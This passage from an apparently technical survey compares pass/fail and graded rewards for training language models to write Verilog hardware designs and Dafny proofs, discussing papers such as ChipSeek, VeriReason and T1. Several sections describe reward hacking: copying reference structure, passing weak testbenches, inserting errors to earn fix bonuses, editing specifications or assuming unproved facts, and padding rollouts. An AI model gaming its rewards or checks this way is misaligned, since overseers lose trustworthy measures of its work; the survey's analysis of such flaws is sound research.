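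This produces an error rate, the share of comparisons where the outputs differ. This score is graded, but the reward depends only on whether it is zero. That is probably wise, as the arbiter from the first section shows. Suppose each unit's request is random in every cycle. The faulty arbiter that always favours unit 0 errs only when both units request and it is unit 1's turn, so it matches the reference in about 87.5% of cycles. An arbiter that follows the right rule for ties but responds one cycle late matches in only about 25%. An arbiter that never grants anything also matches in 25%, since it is right whenever neither unit requests. If the match rate were used as partial credit, the late arbiter, which is nearly finished, would earn the same reward as the one that does nothing.

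A pass/fail reward is only as reliable as the test that produces it. Zhu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, insert subtle errors into clocked reference designs. Their testbench caught 65% of the errors, while testbenches written by DeepSeek-V3 caught 40%. When they compared each reference design with itself, their testbench wrongly reported a difference in 0.3% of cases, against 7.6% for DeepSeek-V3's. A reward based on their testbench therefore rarely rejects a correct design, but it would have given full reward to about a third of the designs with these subtle errors.

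Random inputs also tend to miss bugs that only rare inputs trigger. For example, if a circuit reports whether two 32-bit numbers are equal, the chance that at least one of 100,000 uniformly random pairs is equal is about 1 in 43,000, so a design that always answers "not equal" would almost certainly pass.

Zhu and colleagues collected about 150,000 pieces of Verilog from GitHub, had DeepSeek-V3 describe each one, and had the much larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 write a solution from each description. They then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct to imitate 87,000 of these solutions. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, needs no reward.

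Reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning and used only 3,100 problems. On each of these, DeepSeek-R1's design had matched the original code, two smaller Qwen models had failed five times each, and the fine-tuned model had failed at least once in five attempts. Training used a version of DAPO, so it discarded groups in which all designs passed or all failed.

| Success rate | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
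|---|---|---|---|
| RTLLM v1.1 | 32.2% | 57.4% | 72.9% |
| RTLLM v2 | 36.1% | 57.2% | 68.0% |
| VerilogEval v2, from specifications | 31.3% | 65.2% | 68.8% |

The small model outperformed its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, which scored 64.8% on RTLLM v1.1. On VerilogEval v2, by contrast, fine-tuning produced 33.9 of the 37.5 points gained, and the small model stayed well below DeepSeek-R1's 77.5%. These results show that a sparse reward can work well when the model has a realistic chance of passing, but not whether it would work on tasks that no available model can solve, because Zhu and colleagues removed such tasks from the training set.

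### Credit for designs that fail

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VeriReason*, give partial credit to designs that compile but fail their tests:

- 2.0 if the design passes every test
- 0.1 + S if it compiles but fails a test
- 0 if it does not compile

S is a score between 0 and 1 for how closely the design's syntax tree resembles that of a reference solution. A syntax tree is the structure that a parser extracts from code. For each category of construct, such as ports or blocks of clocked logic, the score is

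0.6 × sequence similarity + 0.5 × overlap − 0.3 × redundancy

Overlap is the share of the reference's elements that also appear in the design, and redundancy is the share of the design's elements that do not appear in the reference. S is a weighted sum over the categories.

None of this partial credit comes from the tests. A design that passes 99 of 100 test vectors earns the same partial credit as one that passes none, if their structures are equally close to the reference. Ignoring the tests can be an advantage. In the earlier multiplier example, the pipeline that lacked one line of reset code passed fewer tests than a design with the wrong architecture. If the reference is a pipeline, structural similarity would probably rank the two correctly. But it would also give a low score to an otherwise sound design with a different architecture and one small error.

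The reward can also favour copying over solving the task. A model that always produces a faulty near-copy earns almost 1.1. A model that tries something different, passes with probability p, and otherwise earns 0.5 has an expected reward of 0.5 + 1.5p, which is more than 1.1 only if p is above 0.4. In *EARL*, Shi and Gao (2025) object similarly to an earlier system's syntax-tree reward, saying that a model can raise its similarity without making the circuit work any better.

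Wang and colleagues trained four models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. They started from a public set of 26,500 problems, checked and partly rewrote the solutions with a GPT model, and generated a testbench with at least 100 test vectors for each problem. They then sampled eight designs per problem and kept the 1,892 problems with a mean reward between 0.3 and 1.8 and a standard deviation above 0.1.

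On VerilogEval-Human, the hand-written part of the first VerilogEval benchmark, supervised fine-tuning raised the success rate of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 23.9% to 43.4%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 47.9%. Across the four models, fine-tuning added 4.4 to 19.5 percentage points and reinforcement learning added another 1.9 to 5.7. Wang and colleagues did not train a model without the similarity term, so it is unclear whether the term contributed to the gain from reinforcement learning. It could have, at least for the smallest model, whose average training reward rose to about 0.8. A pass is worth 2.0, so at most 40% of that model's designs could have been passing.

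EARL gives partial credit in stages that resemble an engineer's checks. A design that doesn't compile gets 0. One that compiles gets an intermediate reward if its module name and ports partly match the specification, and more if they match completely. The highest reward goes to a design that passes an equivalence checker built on Yosys, and designs that nearly pass get slightly less. The interface stage is useful because a testbench can't connect to a module with a misnamed port, so an otherwise correct design would fail every test. Shi and Gao describe the stages but don't give their reward values, so it isn't possible to calculate when a safe failure would earn more than a risky attempt, as it is for VeriReason.

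EARL trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B on specifications, designs and testbenches that GPT-4 wrote, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. The trained model had a success rate of 49.6% on VerilogEval-Human. EARL also introduced a way to change the probabilities of only the words the model was least sure about, on the reasoning that a decision such as which clock edge to use matters more than an inevitable "endmodule".

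Shi and Gao tested this second feature and the choice of training algorithm but didn't compare the staged reward with a pass/fail one. The results for the second feature are also hard to interpret. On the 29 tasks of RTLLM v1.1, the model solved 18 within five attempts when training used every word, 20 when it used only the most uncertain fifth, and 21 when it used all but the most certain fifth.

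### Grading designs that pass

Chen, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *ChipSeek*, use a graded reward mainly for designs that already work. The system checks each response in a fixed order: it compiles the design, runs the tests, synthesises the circuit and measures PPA. If one check fails, all later rewards are 0. The rewards for format, compiling, passing all the tests and synthesis are each 1 or 0. For power, delay and area, the reward is

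value for the reference design ÷ value for the generated design

so a circuit with half the reference's area earns 2 for area.

The arbiter example shows how this differs from VeriReason's formula. Suppose the faulty arbiter, which always favours unit 0, is otherwise close to the reference. In every category it has a sequence similarity of 0.9, an overlap of 0.9 and a redundancy of 0.1. If the category weights add up to 1, S is 0.54 + 0.45 − 0.03 = 0.96. The other design is correct and has the same power and delay as the reference, but it takes up 25% more area.

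| Reward | Arbiter that always favours unit 0 | Correct but larger arbiter |
|---|---|---|
| VeriReason, total | 1.06 | 2.0 |
| ChipSeek, format and compiling | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| ChipSeek, tests and synthesis | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| ChipSeek, power, delay and area | 0, 0 and 0 | 1, 1 and 0.8 |

VeriReason gives the faulty arbiter more than half the reward of a correct one and doesn't reward making the correct one smaller. ChipSeek does reward smaller correct designs, but it gives the faulty arbiter the same reward as any other design that compiles but fails, so a group made up of such designs still produces no update. ChipSeek's reward can take many values, but it does little to fix this problem, which is the main weakness of pass/fail rewards on hard tasks.

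Chen and colleagues standardise each reward separately within the group, as GRPO does with a single reward, and then take a weighted sum of the results to get the total advantage. The weight for passing the tests is fixed. The weights for power, delay and area add up to 1 and depend on what the prompt asks for.

When passes are rare, standardising can hide how good a passing circuit is. If one design in eight passes and the other seven score 0, its standardised area reward is +2.65 whether the circuit is tiny or huge. Its standardised rewards for power, delay and passing the tests are also +2.65. The PPA rewards then indicate only that the design passed. They distinguish good circuits from mediocre ones only when at least two designs in a group pass.

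Of the systems described here, ChipSeek has the most informative experiment on how each part of a reward affects the result. Chen and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, removing a different reward each time, and tested them on RTLLM v2. They measured circuit quality as the product of energy, delay and area relative to the benchmark's own designs, where lower is better.

| Removed reward | Change in success rate (from 71.4%) | Change in energy × delay × area (from 0.81) |
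|---|---|---|
| Format | −10.0 points | +0.08 |
| Compiling | −0.5 | +0.02 |
| Passing all tests | −14.3 | +0.56 |
| Synthesis | −0.2 | +0.05 |
| PPA | −1.4 | +1.10 |

The reward for compiling made almost no difference to correctness. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 440 designs, which would mean that removing the reward led to two fewer correct designs. After fine-tuning, the model's code already compiled about 80% of the time, so the reward had little room to help. A model that rarely produced valid Verilog might have gained more. The large effect of the format reward is surprising, since it only rewards the model for writing out its reasoning before the code.

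Without the test reward, the success rate was still about 57%. If the gate stayed in place during that run, the PPA rewards would still have favoured designs that pass, so the 14.3-point difference probably understates how much a correctness signal helps.

Partial credit seems to do more harm when it keeps its weight for too long. ChipSeek multiplies the rewards for format, compiling and synthesis by weights that shrink as more of the designs in a training batch earn them. When Chen and colleagues held these weights constant, the share of RTLLM v2 tasks that the model solved within five attempts fell from 84.1% to 72.5%. Standardising the rewards may explain the drop. If seven of eight designs compile, the one that fails gets −2.65, as strong a signal as the +2.65 for the only design that passes. Without the shrinking weights, an easy check can keep influencing training as much as a hard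 one.

The PPA rewards improved the circuits. Supervised fine-tuning had made them worse, raising the average product of energy, delay and area from 1.04 to 1.31, but reinforcement learning lowered it to 0.88. In one example, the specification used a chain of multiplexers to describe a barrel shifter, which shifts a word by several places at once. The trained model instead described the shift operation directly and left the choice of gates to the synthesis tool, reducing the area by 13.3%.

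These gains depend on the gate rejecting faulty designs. The reward has no upper limit, and leaving out a feature makes a circuit smaller. If the testbench never raises both requests at once, the faulty arbiter passes and can also earn more for area than the correct one. GPT-5 wrote ChipSeek's testbenches from a prompt that asked for at least ten test cases. The filter checked that each testbench accepted its reference design, but this check can't detect a missing test.

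*Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes another version, ChipSeek-R1, that multiplied the PPA values into a single reward. With a plain product, halving the area exactly offsets doubling the delay, regardless of the engineer's priorities. The paper also criticises such systems for optimising one circuit at a time under one formula, when engineers often want a set of designs that trade off speed, power and area differently.

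### A reward model in place of the simulator

In *VERIRL*, Teng, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to predict which designs would do well in simulation, and used its score as the reward. They started with about 53,000 problems from a public collection and had GPT-4o-mini write five to ten testbenches for each. Another model then wrote ten designs per problem. Each design's initial score r was the share of testbenches it passed.

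Two designs a and b for the same problem become a training pair, with a preferred, if

r(a) > r(b) + 0.4, r(a) > 0.8 and r(b) > 0

The reward model gives each design a score R and is trained to score the preferred design in a pair higher. It models the probability that design a is better than design b as σ(R(a) − R(b)), where the logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The reward is continuous, so two failing designs will almost always get different scores, and training can compute those scores without running a simulation.

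Many of the first designs didn't compile or passed no tests, which left few usable pairs. Teng and colleagues therefore had the model use the compiler's errors or the failed tests to revise every design that scored below 0.2. Each design went through up to two rounds of revision, and the average score of its revisions replaced its original score. If a design with a syntax error scores 0 but its revisions pass 100%, 90% and 80% of the testbenches, its new score is 0.9.

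This rescoring rewards designs for being easy to fix, which the test pass fraction can't measure. The pipelined multiplier that lacked one line would score well, and the design with the wrong architecture would score badly unless the revision replaced it outright. But the score also depends on how good the model is at making repairs. If the pairs use the new scores, as the training formula suggests, a design that doesn't compile can be the preferred one in a pair, and the reward model then learns to score it above a design that passes half its testbenches.

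In the ablation study, rescoring raised the success rate on VerilogEval from 53.2% to 65.3%. But it also increased the number of training pairs from 65,000 to 240,000, so the gain could come from better scores, more data, or both. Also weighting training examples by their reward and by how likely the model was to write them raised the success rate to 69.3%. A second set of results, which shows how the system performs as the number of pairs grows, ends at 76.3%, which doesn't match the 69.3% reported everywhere else for the finished system.

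Teng and colleagues never trained the same model directly on the share of testbenches passed, so their results can't show that using a learned reward to predict the simulator's result is better than running the simulator.

They compared their system with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a numerical reward. This can help prevent reward hacking because the pairs are usually fixed in advance, so the model can't spend thousands of training steps searching for designs that a faulty scorer overrates. But it also can't learn from its own new mistakes, and errors in the tests that produced the pairs still affect the training.

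With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, supervised fine-tuning alone reached 42.1% on VerilogEval, preference optimisation reached 47.6% and the full system reached 69.3%. The full system also includes another round of supervised training on 39,000 high-scoring solutions from an earlier version of the model, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two methods.

### Credit for parts of a design

All four graded systems score only complete responses. *StepPRM-RTL* (2026) instead splits the design process into steps, each consisting of a short explanation and a code edit. A reward model scores each new step based on the specification and the steps so far. This makes the feedback denser, because each step gets its own graded score. The system also uses these scores in a tree search, which tries several possible next steps and continues from the promising ones.

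The reward model learns to rank steps and to predict a numerical reward for each. It has to predict because a half-written module usually can't be simulated. Its scores are therefore estimates of future success, like the potential Φ in reward shaping, and tools can't detect some of its errors until the design is finished. When an agent repairs existing code, the project often still compiles after an edit, so the agent can run the actual tests instead of relying on a prediction.

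With RTL, a training system could also divide credit by output signal. Suppose a model writes an adder with two outputs, the sum and an overflow flag, and in the testbench the sum is always right but the flag is sometimes wrong. A tool can trace which lines influence each output. The training system could then reward the lines that affect only the sum, even though the design fails. This would help most with modules that have many independent outputs, and little with the arbiter, where the same few lines determine both grants.

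The finished-design rewards above don't teach a model to use tools. CodeV-R1, VeriReason, EARL, ChipSeek and VeriRL all train a model to write a module in one response, without seeing compiler or simulator output before it submits. Rewarding an agent for checking and revising its work is harder. If it gets a bonus for every error it fixes, it can introduce errors just to fix them, which is the same flaw as in the cyclist's points for riding in the right direction. One safeguard is to give the bonus, like the PPA reward, only if the final design passes. An agent could still add pointless checks to a correct design, and the bonus again provides no signal when every rollout fails.

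### How much of the improvement comes from the reward

Four of the systems started from versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and report success rates on VerilogEval-Human, which makes a rough comparison possible.

| System | What a failing design can earn | Before training | After fine-tuning | Finished system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeV-R1, Zhu and colleagues | Nothing | 31.9% | 65.7% | 69.9% |
| VeriReason, Wang and colleagues | Credit for similar structure | 23.9% | 43.4% | 47.9% |
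| ChipSeek, Chen and colleagues | Credit for format and compiling | 27.8% | 34.7% | 62.2% |
| VeriRL, Teng and colleagues | A learned score | 31.0% | 42.1% | 69.3% |

The models are identical or nearly identical, but their scores before training differ by eight points, so the evaluations must differ in sampling settings, prompts or something else. That gap is larger than the gain from reinforcement learning in CodeV-R1 or VeriReason, so small differences between the finished systems mean very little.

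ChipSeek and VeriRL gained over 27 points after fine-tuning and CodeV-R1 gained about four, but this difference also doesn't show that models learn more from graded rewards. CodeV-R1 had already learned from 87,000 solutions by a much stronger model and had less room to improve. VeriRL's gain includes the effect of extra supervised training. ChipSeek's gain comes from its reinforcement-learning stage, but tests with rewards removed suggest that most of the improvement in correctness came from the pass/fail test reward and the format reward, and very little from the rewards for compiling or synthesis.

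The evidence that PPA rewards improve PPA is fairly strong. These four systems provide almost no evidence on whether partial credit for failing designs helps, because none of them compares graded rewards with pass/fail rewards while keeping the data, model and training method the same. Researchers have run such controlled comparisons mainly on software tasks.

### Coverage as a reward for writing testbenches

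An agent that writes the testbench instead of the design needs a different reward, since there may be no single correct testbench to compare with. Coverage is an obvious candidate because the simulator reports it automatically. It is dense in value, since it rises gradually as the tests reach more of the code, and it is also dense in content when the agent gets a list of the exact lines or branches it missed.

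The purpose of a testbench is to find bugs, and coverage measures only the first of the four steps needed to find one. The test has to run the faulty code, the fault has to produce a wrong value, the wrong value has to reach an output, and the testbench has to compare that output with the right answer. If coverage is the whole reward, the agent has no reason to write comparisons, and it may have a reason to leave them out, since a wrong comparison might make a valid testbench fail.

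A testbench also has to accept correct designs. Zhu and colleagues criticise VeriPrefer, a training system that optimises its testbenches for coverage, because some of those testbenches reject the reference code they were meant to verify. A model trained on the results would lose reward for correct designs.

The tests that Zhu and colleagues ran on their own testbench suggest a better reward. A program can insert known faults into a reference design and run the agent's testbench on every version. The reward is then

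0 if the testbench rejects the reference; otherwise, the share of faulty versions that it rejects

For the arbiter, the faulty versions could include one that always favours unit 0, one that grants both units at once, and one that answers a cycle late. A testbench without comparisons scores 0. One that checks only that the grants are never high together scores one third, because it catches only the second faulty version. This reward is still dense in value, but unlike coverage, it requires all four steps.

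Rewarding a testbench for catching inserted faults requires a trusted reference, and it takes more simulation than rewarding coverage because every testbench has to run on many versions of the design. The reward is still a proxy, since the inserted faults may be easier or harder to find than the mistakes that engineers and models make. If every inserted fault is a changed operator or a swapped constant, an agent can earn the full reward without testing for a rule that the designer forgot to implement.

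## Does a denser reward train a better model?

A denser reward sometimes trains a better model, but the simplest kind, the share of tests passed, mostly doesn't. The clearest controlled comparisons come from software and formal verification, not from RTL. Their lessons about training should largely apply to RTL too, because RTL systems use the same algorithms, and a testbench with several tests gives the same kind of partial score as a software test suite. The gains will probably differ in size, since they depend on how often the model already succeeds and on what each check covers.

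### Partial credit against pass/fail on coding problems

Li and colleagues, whose grid-product example appeared earlier, made the most direct comparison. They trained two versions of each of three models, with 4 or 7 billion weights, on 3,521 programming problems. The two versions differed only in their reward, which was pass/fail for one and the fraction of tests passed for the other. Each run lasted 768 updates, with 64 problems per update and 16 rollouts per problem.

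Most of the runs used GRPO. For one model, the comparison was repeated with RLOO, which subtracts the mean reward of the other rollouts in the group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Every model was then tested on 403 new problems.

| Model and method | Success rate, pass/fail | Success rate, partial credit | Solved within 16 attempts, pass/fail | Solved within 16 attempts, partial credit |
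|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Partial credit never raised the success rate by more than 0.3 points, and it lowered the share of problems solved within 16 attempts in all four comparisons. The drops are small, about seven to nine problems out of 403, but they would matter to anyone who samples many designs and keeps the best, because none of the designs for those problems would be correct.

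With GRPO and the first model, partial credit was clearly ahead of pass/fail in the early updates, but pass/fail then caught up. The early lead was much weaker with RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation amplifies partial scores while complete passes are still rare. A team that can train only briefly might still prefer partial credit.

In the first GRPO comparison, partial credit helped the model solve few, if any, of the problems on which pass/fail gives no signal, which is the main hope for it. Of the 3,521 training problems, both versions of the model solved 2,650 and neither solved 774. Of the remaining 97, one version solved 52 and the other solved 45.

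Li and colleagues also tried two fixes on that model. In the first, they sorted the tests into easy, medium and hard, based on how often models of different ability passed them, and gave the harder tests more weight. This reached a success rate of 40.4%, with 55.3% solved within 16 attempts. In the second, they used partial credit for the first 256 updates and pass/fail for the rest, hoping to keep the fast start without the later harm. This reached 40.6% and 57.8%, almost exactly the same as pass/fail alone.

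### Which way the updates point

The partial scores were dense. Of the groups whose rewards differed, 77.5% contained at least three distinct values, and 47.2% of the rollouts in those groups scored strictly between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues therefore checked whether updates based on these scores moved the model towards correct programs.

They took a checkpoint from early in a GRPO run with partial credit and selected problems on which all 16 rollouts had failed. They had a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, write correct solutions, and kept the 392 problems where it succeeded. For each problem, they made one small GRPO update from the failed rollouts and measured

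change = log(probability of the correct solution after the update) − log(its probability before)

A positive value means that the update made this solution more likely. Most values were close to zero. As a control, the researchers added a reworded copy of the correct solution to the group and repeated the update. The probability of the original solution then rose noticeably, whether or not the failed programs earned partial credit. The method can therefore detect a useful update. The values near zero indicate that the update did little to make the correct solution more likely when every program in the group had failed.

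To see why, they measured the effect of each failed program separately on 20 of the problems. In many groups, some programs raised the probability of the correct solution and others lowered it, so the effects partly cancelled.

DeepSeek-R1 then compared every failed program with the correct solution. Li and colleagues counted a program as helpful if it was close to the correct solution and needed only small fixes, and as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, relied on shortcuts that happened to suit the tests, or was too slow. Of the 392 groups, 318 contained both kinds, and in 116 of those (36.5%) the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one. In 225 of the 392 groups (57.4%), partial credit made at least one harmful program more likely and at least one helpful program less likely.

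These figures show that conflicts are common, but not that they are large. A group of 16 counts as conflicting if it has even one badly ranked pair. In nearly two thirds of the mixed groups, the best helpful program did at least as well as the best harmful one. The measurement also tracks only one correct solution per problem, so it would miss an update that made a different correct solution more likely. Some programs labeled "harmful" may therefore have a sound algorithm that differs from DeepSeek-R1's. Still, updates that mostly cancel would explain why the denser reward was no better, and the earlier multiplier example shows how the same conflict can arise in RTL.

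### Credit for parts of a proof

The largest advantage for a graded reward comes from formal verification of software. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained agents to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Each program comes with a specification. For a function that searches an array for a value, the specification might say that

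1. the returned position lies between 0 and the array's length;
2. if it is less than the length, the array holds the value there;
3. no earlier position holds the value.

The verifier turns the specification and the code into proof obligations, statements it must prove for all inputs. It then lists the ones it could not prove. It usually needs annotations to succeed. A typical annotation is a loop invariant, a fact that stays true on every pass through a loop.

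Ma and colleagues sort the obligations into five categories: conditions that hold when a function ends (postconditions), conditions that hold when it is called (preconditions), safety (such as staying within an array), loop invariants and termination. In each category, the score is the share of the required obligations that the verifier did not report as failed. A weighted average of these scores gives a number Ω between 0 and 1. For writing code, postconditions have a weight of 1, preconditions and safety 0.5, and the other two categories 0.25. If a task has three postconditions and two safety obligations, a program that fails one postcondition gets

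Ω = (1 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1) ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.78

A program that verifies completely gets a 2-point bonus, so it always scores higher than a partial proof. An agent loses 1 point and the bonus if it changes the specification, and 3 points if it tells the verifier to assume something it should prove. The system counts the required obligations before the rollout starts, so an agent can't raise its score by adding trivial ones.

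The agent gets up to 20 turns, in which it can run the program, read the verifier's diagnostics and revise its work. Ma and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model in this environment using GRPO, with eight rollouts per task. They then repeated the training with otherwise the same settings but a reward of 1 for a sound proof and 0 for anything else. In annotation repair, the agent receives correct code and writes only the annotations, while in code generation it writes both the code and the annotations.

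| Training | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Imitating reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Pass/fail reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Graded reward | 76.7% | 93.5% |

The code-generation figures are consistent with a test set of 124 programs, in which case the results for the two rewards would differ by 28 programs. In annotation repair, they differ by only about two.

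The code-generation runs also used a helper model, trained on annotation repair and then frozen. It rewrote the annotations of each submission, and the rollout kept the higher of the scores before and after the rewrite. The pass/fail run's helper was trained with pass/fail rewards, so the two runs also differed slightly in their helpers. But the helper can't explain the result, because the graded reward reached 88.7% without one, well above the 71.0% that pass/fail reached with one.

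However, the two rewards differ in more than partial credit. The graded reward scores cheating below an honest failure, while the pass/fail reward gives both 0, so some of the gain could come from the penalty for cheating. Ma and colleagues also report the checkpoint from each run that scored best on the test programs, which makes all the trained figures slightly too high.

They used a similar reward for a task closer to RTL repair, where the agent must fix a reported bug in a real Python project and prove a model of the fix. The reward for the fix is the share of the bug's failing tests that now pass, minus the share of previously passing tests that now fail, plus a bonus for a complete fix that breaks nothing. With the helper, the share of bugs fixed rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. Without it, the share went from 62.4% to 68.8%, with no clear trend during training. They report no run with a pass/fail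 reward for this task, so we can't tell whether partial credit caused these gains.

### Tying partial scores to correctness

Ma and colleagues limit the influence of partial credit by giving a large bonus for success. Two other systems combine graded scores with pass/fail in different ways, and both beat pass/fail alone.

*Beyond Binary* introduces the first, VeRPO, which changes how much each test counts. Test suites tend to contain many easy tests. For 53% of the problems in its training collection, more than nine tenths of the tests were ones that the untrained model's programs passed over 80% of the time. These tests dominate an ordinary test pass fraction. VeRPO measures the share ρ of the current programs that pass each test and sets

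weight of a test = exp(−αρ) ÷ (number of tests with a similar ρ)

where α controls how strongly the reward favours hard tests. Suppose 90% of programs pass each of eight tests and 10% pass each of two others. In the ordinary fraction, the eight easy tests make up 80% of the score. Dividing by the number of similar tests makes the two sets count equally, and with α = 1, the two hard tests together count more than twice as much as the eight easy ones.

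VeRPO computes one advantage from these weighted scores and another from a pass/fail reward, then adds them. The pass/fail reward is slightly smaller for each extra attempt the model needs. The experiments used about 7,400 problems and a model with 8 billion weights. The model had either one attempt per problem or up to four, with the test results provided after each attempt. VeRPO's average success rate across six benchmarks was 1.26 points higher than pass/fail GRPO's with one attempt and 3.12 points higher with up to four.

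The largest gain was on difficult problems from the competition site Codeforces. Testing versions with parts removed on these problems helps show where the gain came from.

| Reward, with up to four attempts | Success rate on Codeforces |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pass/fail | 31.6% |
| Test pass fraction alone | 29.4% |
| VeRPO's pass/fail part alone | 34.7% |
| VeRPO's pass/fail part and the test pass fraction | 35.8% |
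| VeRPO's weighted tests alone | 37.6% |
| VeRPO, complete | 40.4% |

By itself, the ordinary test pass fraction did worse than pass/fail, as the results of Li and colleagues would suggest. About 3 of the 8.8 points gained required no partial credit. Adding the ordinary fraction contributed one more point, while adding the weighted version instead contributed nearly six. The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because both find the ordinary fraction unhelpful by itself and VeRPO's average gain is small in the single-attempt setting that Li and colleagues studied.

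It is less clear why the weights helped in one case but not the other. Li and colleagues fixed their weights in advance using other models and did not combine them with a pass/fail reward. VeRPO recalculates its weights for every group, so a test loses weight as the model learns to pass it.

Even these weights don't reflect which tests matter. In the earlier multiplier example, only one of the four designs passes the test that feeds in a new pair every cycle, and only one passes the hardest reset test, so both tests get the same weight. The design that handles one multiplication at a time passes that reset test and two easier ones, so it still scores higher than the pipeline that lacks one line, whatever the value of α.

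Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, describe the other system, HERO, which they tested on maths problems. Its graded score comes from a learned reward model, like VeriRL's. To stop this score from overruling the checker that compares the answer with the correct one, HERO squeezes it into one of two ranges:

- from −α to α if the checker rejects the answer
- from 1 − β to 1 + β if the checker accepts it

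If α and β are both 0.05, the best rejected answer gets a reward of 0.05 and the worst accepted answer gets 0.95. Tao and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion weights on 2,000 problems whose answers are easy to check. It averaged 62.0% on four benchmarks when trained with the checker and reward model together, 58.3% with the checker alone, and 56.4% with the reward model alone. On two sets of problems whose answers are hard to check automatically, where GPT-4o judged the answers, the averages were 66.3%, 57.1% and 54.6%, in the same order. Grading the rejected answers helped more than grading the accepted ones.

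Part of this gain probably depends on maths checkers rejecting correct answers, which RTL testbenches do less often. On a set of problems chosen to be hard to check, the rule-based checkers accepted only 10% to 68% of the correct answers, often rejecting the others because of formatting. A learned score can give a wrongly rejected answer some credit. CodeV-R1's testbenches err mainly by accepting faulty designs, and HERO would give such a design a reward close to 1, whatever its learned score.

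The narrow range also protects the model less than it seems to, because basic GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, which cancels the effect of the narrow range. When every answer in a group fails, the learned score alone determines which failures become more likely.

### An agent paid for each check it passes

These experiments involve short programs or proofs. A hardware agent working on a repository may need dozens of tool calls, and there the most relevant large experiment concerns an agent that works in a Linux terminal. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, trained a 122-billion-parameter model on tasks such as searching hundreds of code changes for the one that introduced a bug, repairing it and rebuilding the software. A hidden verifier reports on a list of assertions, each covering one requirement. The reward is

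number of assertions passed ÷ 20

The divisor is the same for every task, so passing 10 of 20 assertions earns 0.5, while passing 2 of 4 earns 0.1. Half of the tasks have four assertions or fewer, and about a tenth have more than 20. Yang and colleagues chose to reward the number of assertions passed rather than the fraction because their task generator gives harder tasks more assertions, each meant to represent roughly the same amount of work.

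Unlike the rewards above, this one includes no bonus for finishing. An agent that solves a task with four assertions earns 0.2, and one that passes only three earns 0.15. By the earlier reasoning about habits A and B, this should favour safe partial solutions over risky complete ones. If the verifier's detailed report is missing, the reward falls back to pass/fail, so an agent that solves the same task would earn 1.

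The training method also differs from GRPO. The system runs each task once per update, so it has no group to compare with, and it relies on a critic, a second copy of the model that predicts the final reward from an unfinished rollout. In their configuration, the advantage of each word is

final reward − the critic's prediction just before that word

For example, suppose the critic predicts a reward of 0.10 at the start and 0.25 once the agent has located the bug. The agent then deletes a file it needed and ends with a reward of 0.15. The early words get an advantage of +0.05, and the words just after the discovery get −0.10. GRPO would give every word the same advantage. The critic has to be trained first, which Yang and colleagues did on another set of tasks. An untrained critic's predictions were initially far worse than guessing the average reward every time. The pretrained critic's predictions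 explained 71% to 86% of the variation in reward once that share had levelled off.

The agent started from a fine-tuned model that solved 49.4% of the 89 tasks in the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark. After 10 updates it solved 56.2%, and after 110 it solved 64.0%. On a separate set of 100 harder tasks, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 28.3% to 38.0%.

An earlier pass/fail run reached only 47.2%, but that doesn't show how much the graded reward helped. It began from the original model, which solved 43.8%, and used a different set of tasks and an untrained critic. It also lacked a technique that keeps the model's internal routing the same during text generation and training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no run in which only the reward differs.

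In experiments with a smaller, 27-billion-parameter model, rewarding the agent for each assertion it passed made rollouts keep getting longer, apparently because an agent that continues may pass a few more checks. Penalizing length did not solve the problem, and in one run the average grew past 50 turns. With the large model, the average number of turns per training rollout rose from about 10 to 21 and then levelled off.

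Agents may take more turns for reasons other than gaming. In one run, a configuration error made 98.3% of the agent's attempts to summarise its own history fail, so agents repeated finished work and the average rose from 22 turns to 30. Long rollouts use a lot of compute whatever the cause. On the benchmark, the final model averaged 94.4 turns per task, up from 31.5 before reinforcement learning, but its solve rate on the hardest group of tasks rose only from 30% to 33%. In RTL, many of those turns could be simulations or synthesis runs.

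### Why the results disagree

Partial credit has the most room to help when almost every rollout fails, which is how Ma and colleagues explain their code generation result. But their two tasks started from nearly the same success rate, and the graded reward led by 22.5 points in one and 1.5 in the other. Tasks with the same average success rate can still differ in how often every rollout in a group fails. If the untrained model solves every problem two thirds of the time, all eight rollouts fail in only about one group in 6,500. If it always solves two thirds of the problems and never solves the rest, all eight fail in a third of the groups. Code generation may be closer to the second case, and the share of completely failed groups in each task would show whether it is.

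Other evidence suggests that a lack of passes isn't the whole explanation. In the VeRPO experiments, 60% to 70% of the groups under pass/fail produced no update because their rewards were identical. Using the ordinary fraction of tests passed as the reward produced updates from many of those groups, yet the model ended up worse on Codeforces. Li and colleagues measured gradients in groups where every program failed and found that the updates barely helped.

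Another possibility is that partial credit works when each check marks a step that a correct solution also needs. Locating a bug is useful even if the agent fails to fix it, but a brute-force program may have to be thrown away even if it passes many tests. This would fit the good results on terminal tasks and the poor results with ordinary test suites.

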